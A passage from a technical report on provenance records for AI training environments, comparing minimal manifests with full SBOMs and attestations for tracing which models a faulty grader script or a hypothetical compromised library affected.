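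That last limit is important for repair-env because following grade.py's imports would find the library that reads test results, but not conftest.py, which no script needs to import. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla recommend combining the import analysis with records of what each job read. The maintainer could log every file that grade.py and pytest open during the test of the 2,000 reference fixes, and compare the log with the manifest and the SBOMs.

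### Minimal and full records

A laboratory could adopt only the parts that the tracing search used. It would store a manifest for every environment release and write a run record that lists the manifest digests, starting checkpoints and sources of training data. These records are small. The digests of all 92 models take up about three kilobytes. Full adoption would add signed provenance, in-toto attestations and an SBOM for every image.

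| Question | Minimal records | Full records |
|---|---|---|
| Which checkpoints did this exact grade.py affect? | Yes | Yes |
| Which distilled models did it affect? | Yes | Yes |
| Which images contain a compromised library? | Only by opening the images | Yes, if the SBOMs are complete |
| Which base image and commit did an image come from? | No | Yes |
| Did a file change between review and build? | No | Yes |
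| Who approved the faulty grader? | No | Yes, if the source platform recorded the review |
| Did someone alter the run record later? | No | Yes, if the platform signed it |
| Did the company behind the hosted judge change the model? | No | Only if the saved replies reveal it |
| Were the rewards wrong? | No | Only by scoring the saved attempts again |

For the faulty grade.py, both sets of records give the same 53 models. A laboratory with limited time should therefore start with the minimal records, and start early, because nobody can reliably reconstruct afterwards which files hundreds of machines had loaded at update 1,900. SBOMs can wait longer, since a scanner can still produce a usable one from an old image if the laboratory kept it. Build provenance and reviews record events, so the laboratory can't recreate them later by scanning an image.

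The full records are most useful when the investigation doesn't start from a file in the manifest. Suppose the malicious pluggy 1.5.0 is in 12 of the images that releases 1.4.0 and 1.4.1 share, but in none of the images for release 1.3.0. The minimal records don't list pluggy, so the investigator would have to open as many as 80 images. With SBOMs, they can search for the package, match the 12 image digests to the two releases and follow the same links as before. Run C is now affected too, because correcting grade.py by hand didn't change its images. The list now has 73 models: run A's checkpoints from update 1,900 onwards, all of runs B and C, and model D.
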